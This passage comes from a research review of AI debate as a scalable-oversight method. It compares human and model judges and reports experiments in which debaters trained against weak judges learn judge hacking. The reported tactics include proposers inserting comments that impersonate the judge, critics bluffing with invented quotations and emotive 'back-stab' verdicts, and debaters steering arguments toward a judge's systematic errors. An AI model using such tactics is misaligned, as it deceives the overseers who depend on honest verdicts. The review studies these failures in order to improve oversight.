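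The cooperative format assumes that the experts reason in good faith, whereas debate is meant to work even when one of them does not. The cooperative format's success with weak judges is therefore not a reason to trust it with a deceptive system. The task probably also explains part of the difference from Elasky and colleagues' results. Gemini 3 Flash solves only one ARC puzzle in eight by itself, but it can check a critic's claim about a grid by looking at the grid. A small model has no comparable way to check a claim about graduate-level chemistry.

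### People who already have an opinion

Human judges usually have some view of a question before the debate begins, and Carro and colleagues measured these views. They collected 507 judgements in five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, and about half chose the false one.

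Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them that decade but gave up when they proved unviable. Participants read a debate of three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
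|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

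Still, the debate did not make people reliable judges. Their accuracy of 57.6%, or 53 right answers out of 92, is not far above chance on a two-way choice, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Their accuracy started low because people with a false general belief usually picked the specific statement that went with it, so a debate that only made them unsure would have raised it towards 50%. But random switching cannot fully explain the improvement, since 35% of those who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with only 11% of those who began with the right one. This suggests that the debate did move people towards the truth.

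Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value is 1.0, so this difference is not evidence of transfer. The argument for transfer rests on how close 58.4% is to the 57.6% in the main experiment, but with groups this small the real difference could be as much as 15 points one way or 13 the other. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements without having experts verify them, and the answers depend on facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so these judges were weaker mainly in what they knew.

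Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people have stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The models could cite reference sources, so some of the gain may have come from evidence that the judges lacked.

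A lone consultant too easily swayed judges who already held opinions. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood, and those with mainstream views kept it only 39.5% of the time. An opposing debater gave some protection, as mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. This is why debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, than for sceptics, at 4.7 points (p = 0.2). After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate.

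A judge's opinion of the AI system can matter as much as an opinion about the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were in fact right three times in four. In their first study, 192 people questioned the model about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Their final answers were 71% accurate, so they would have done better to accept the model's answers. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same benefit in open debate, but in this study there was no matching loss when the model was right.

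In the second study, 106 freelancers read the model's answer to each of 48 questions, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. Ten others, who did the research without seeing an AI answer, were just as accurate on average, and two of them were more accurate than all 106. Guessing what a capable system would say might sway a judge in the same way, which Recchia and colleagues call implicit consultancy. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its consultant argued for assigned answers.

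### Models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to model judges, first without planting any belief in them.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
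| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker models, which do not. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often than people were, even after debates that seem to have misled it, so the contrast does not show that people were the better judges. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already and had little to learn. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, is more worrying because it was right nearly three quarters of the time alone but fell to chance after reading the arguments.

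To imitate prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues then instructed models to hold either the true or the false general statement, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate raised GPT-4o to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1%, but produced no significant gain for the other three large models. The researchers had told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They told models to judge as particular participants, with the same background and opinions, and these models reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o with no such role.

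### Panels of judges

Several judges can outperform one if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with people by sorting existing verdicts into 72 groups of three, each from judges who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% afterwards, the best result for people in any of the experiments (p = .028 for both increases).

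Most of that rise came from the debate, not the panel. Single judges in the debate and group-discussion experiments were right about 61% of the time after reading. If three such judges erred independently, their majority would be right about 66% of the time, so a panel this small could not have added much. Discussing the question in a chat room did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

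The panels of models combined judges with planted true and false beliefs, and one side always had a majority of one. No panel was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the copies did not have to agree, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time.

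This pattern reversed when panels mixed different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, although their accuracy before the debate was already 61.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not be due to the variety of models.

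## Judges that debaters are trained to convince

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems, so a judge's accuracy on finished debates is not enough to show how accurate it will be once debaters are trained to convince it. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of debates between two untrained models, and most of its mistakes come from favoring long answers. Training rewards debaters for winning, so a debater that happens to win with a long, wrong answer learns to write more of them. The same judge's accuracy then falls well below 90%.

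Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but the researchers made debaters persuasive by picking the best of 16 drafts. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, explain that this can't substitute for training, because picking among drafts only finds behaviour that the original model already shows fairly often. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model a little after each batch of rewards, so it can gradually reach behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

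Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from training on school arithmetic. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model being trained correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge model nearly five times its size accepted the answer. Judges make such mistakes before training starts, and training makes the answers that cause them more common. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that when a model trains against its own judgements, with no reference answer, its verdicts do not necessarily track whether its answers are correct.

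### Errors that a debater can aim for

A judge's mistakes do the most damage when they are systematic. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such mistakes can let a dishonest debater win. In a 2026 talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris said this is because debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

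In the prime-counting game, one consistent error by the judge can be enough for a dishonest debater to win every time. Suppose the judge recognises every prime up to 128 but also believes that 91, which is 7 times 13, is prime. There are 31 primes up to 128, and Alice says there are 32. At each split, she adds the extra prime to the half that contains 91. Bob has to pick that half because the other count is true, and after seven splits he arrives at 91. The judge calls it prime, and Alice wins. This judge is right about 127 numbers out of 128, or 99.2%, but gets every debate wrong against a debater who knows about the error. If the judge instead made one mistake at random in every 128 tests, Alice could not steer the debate towards it and would win less than 1% of the time.

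Bob could correct this judge by pointing out that 7 times 13 is 91, but only if the judge accepted the correction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it, and that even trained judges show hindsight bias and make mistakes with statistics. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also treats systematic human error as a weakness of debate and looks for a protocol that would partly get round it. Voudouris, who works at the institute, proposes juries, which help only if the jurors don't share the same biases.

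Experiments on finished debates rarely test for this weakness. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements, so the results show how well judges do on average rather than on the worst claims a debater could lead them to.

### Training with and without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early positive result from training debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself about stories hidden from the judge. Judge accuracy rose by about four percentage points, whereas earlier work had found no significant increase. The debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

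Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights they kept fixed. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model they trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

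In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and wrote a short critique, which the judge also saw. The same model learned to be both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it, so the critic gained even when the judge rejected a correct solution.

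Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but withheld them from this training, using them only to detect hacking. They counted it as hacking if the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell during training. This correlation is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones gives 85 correct verdicts, for a correlation of 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones, 77 verdicts are still correct, but the correlation drops to 0.24.

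| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, no judge | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers, which shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve, beat the baseline by 4.7 percentage points. Debate beat the baseline by 2.1 points, recovering about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge (2.1 ÷ 4.7).

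The baseline's decline after the peak matters more than this small gain. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

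With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. This is valuable because developers would use debate on problems whose answers they don't know, so they couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. However, debate with a critic took more training steps to reach its peak. Half of each batch went to training the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

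Debate training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer this instruction, it complied at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. It later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The baseline also recovered, though it later hacked the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and did not try it on a model that had learned to deceive through training.

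### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. It was much easier to hack, even with a critic. Letting the proposer rebut the critique partly made up for this. The correlation held up best with both a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the trained model was almost as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with only a critique.

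In preliminary tests, the rebuttal brought no advantage with the stronger judge. This may help explain why extra rounds made no difference in the 2024 Google DeepMind study of untrained debaters, since a judge who can already cope with a debate gains little from more rounds. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that more rounds reduced judge hacking. They selected the best of many drafts instead of training the debaters, and their tasks included programming and formal proofs.

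The rebuttal did not make the debaters more honest. Before the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Nearly all its valid criticisms were about copying mistakes. The proposer's rebuttals also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative support for extra turns, though it was not the behaviour they had hoped for.

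### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, even the stronger judge favoured long answers, so the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The limits kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them with limits like these.

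A word limit stops a critic from padding without removing the reason critics pad. It also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in enough detail. In the theory of debate, a judge can follow a long argument because each step is small, but a critic limited to 100 words can't include many steps.

Instructing the critic to be honest did not replace the limit. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to flaws that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, when it behaved the same as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections concerned steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and each vote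 was worth an eighth of a point.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether telling the truth is the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could recognise errors, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes too noisy. The task may also have been unusually demanding, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and not the reasoning. Even after spotting a flaw, it might have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer was wrong.

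In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic came to dominate the debate. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the harder problems in a competition mathematics dataset, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, ending between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. But when the critic had two turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

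The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then declare the solution incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab". The same trend developed more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a harsh critic cuts the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 10%. Correct solutions still score higher than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to write them, though it would learn nothing if the judge came to reject everything. A developer who only wants a better proposer might tolerate this kind of hacking, but tolerating it would be dangerous in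 a system that also uses the verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models and problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used, and the judge in one of their comparisons was almost perfect at the start. Kenton and colleagues believe that Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words, to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind experiment used a more capable model and harder problems, so both the proposer and the critic had something to learn besides persuasion.

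Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. Their critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, faced no penalty for lying, and had the last word. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make debate robust or only shift the hacking elsewhere.

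These rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic in the main Google DeepMind experiment also gained from every rejection and spoke last, yet the judge remained reliable. Length might account for the difference. Wells and colleagues' critics could write several times as much as Google DeepMind's word limits allowed, and a Google DeepMind critic with no limit came to dominate in much the same way. Speaking order probably matters more when the judge is weak. Giving the proposer the last word helped the weakened Flash Lite, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did badly in debates that included a rebuttal but ended with the critic. No experiment has varied length and speaking order separately with the same models, and Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single training run of each kind on one dataset.

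It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that an unchanging critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn along with the proposer. But when selecting among drafts, Gould and colleagues found that improving the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as improving both. If this also holds in training, developers could avoid teaching a critic to bluff. However, an unchanging critic may miss new tricks that the proposer learns, and selecting among drafts produces few such tricks.

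### The judge's quality or the gap

Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. This could be because the judge is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because the model is much more capable than the judge. Their own test with the weakened judge changed both at once. If the judge's accuracy is the cause, developers can measure it before training and improve it, but if the cause is the gap in capability, a better judge will help only until a more capable model arrives.

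Wang tried to separate the two explanations by training small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic without a critic. Each model trained against several frozen judges, making 12 pairings. Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality as the probability that it would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows five of the judges used to train the smaller model, which initially solved 33% of the test problems.

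| Judge | Quality before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were harder to fool. But size was not the only factor, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting very different shares of wrong answers. The error rate of even the best of them roughly tripled, while the model it was training got no better at arithmetic. Part of this lack of improvement was due to the model rather than the judge, because the smaller model did not clearly improve when Wang rewarded it for correct answers either. The larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points with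 that reward, but none of the judges raised its accuracy by more than four points.

Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they trained, so the size gap here mostly reflects how much larger the judge was. In the two pairings compared here, the judge with the larger relative size advantage was fooled sooner. Wang counted a judge as fooled once it accepted half of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. This took about 26 training steps for a 3-billion-parameter judge paired with a 0.5-billion model (a ratio of about six), and about 90 for a 7-billion judge paired with a 1.5-billion model (about five).

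Across the 12 pairings, the depth of hacking had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's quality and −0.30 with the judge's lead over the model. This favours quality as the explanation, but with so few pairings Wang could not rule out that the true correlations are equal. In the one pairing where the judge was smaller than the model, the judge was fooled no sooner than one of the model's own size. However, this smaller judge could solve about as many problems as the model, so it was hardly weaker in the sense that matters for debate. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are far less capable than the systems they supervise.

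Wells and colleagues think developers may use their most capable models as judges, which would both improve the judge and narrow the gap between it and the debaters. Developers could fine-tune such a judge on disputes that people can decide, until it is at least as accurate as people are. Its accuracy on harder disputes would depend on how well that training generalises, and developers would have no human verdicts to check it against.
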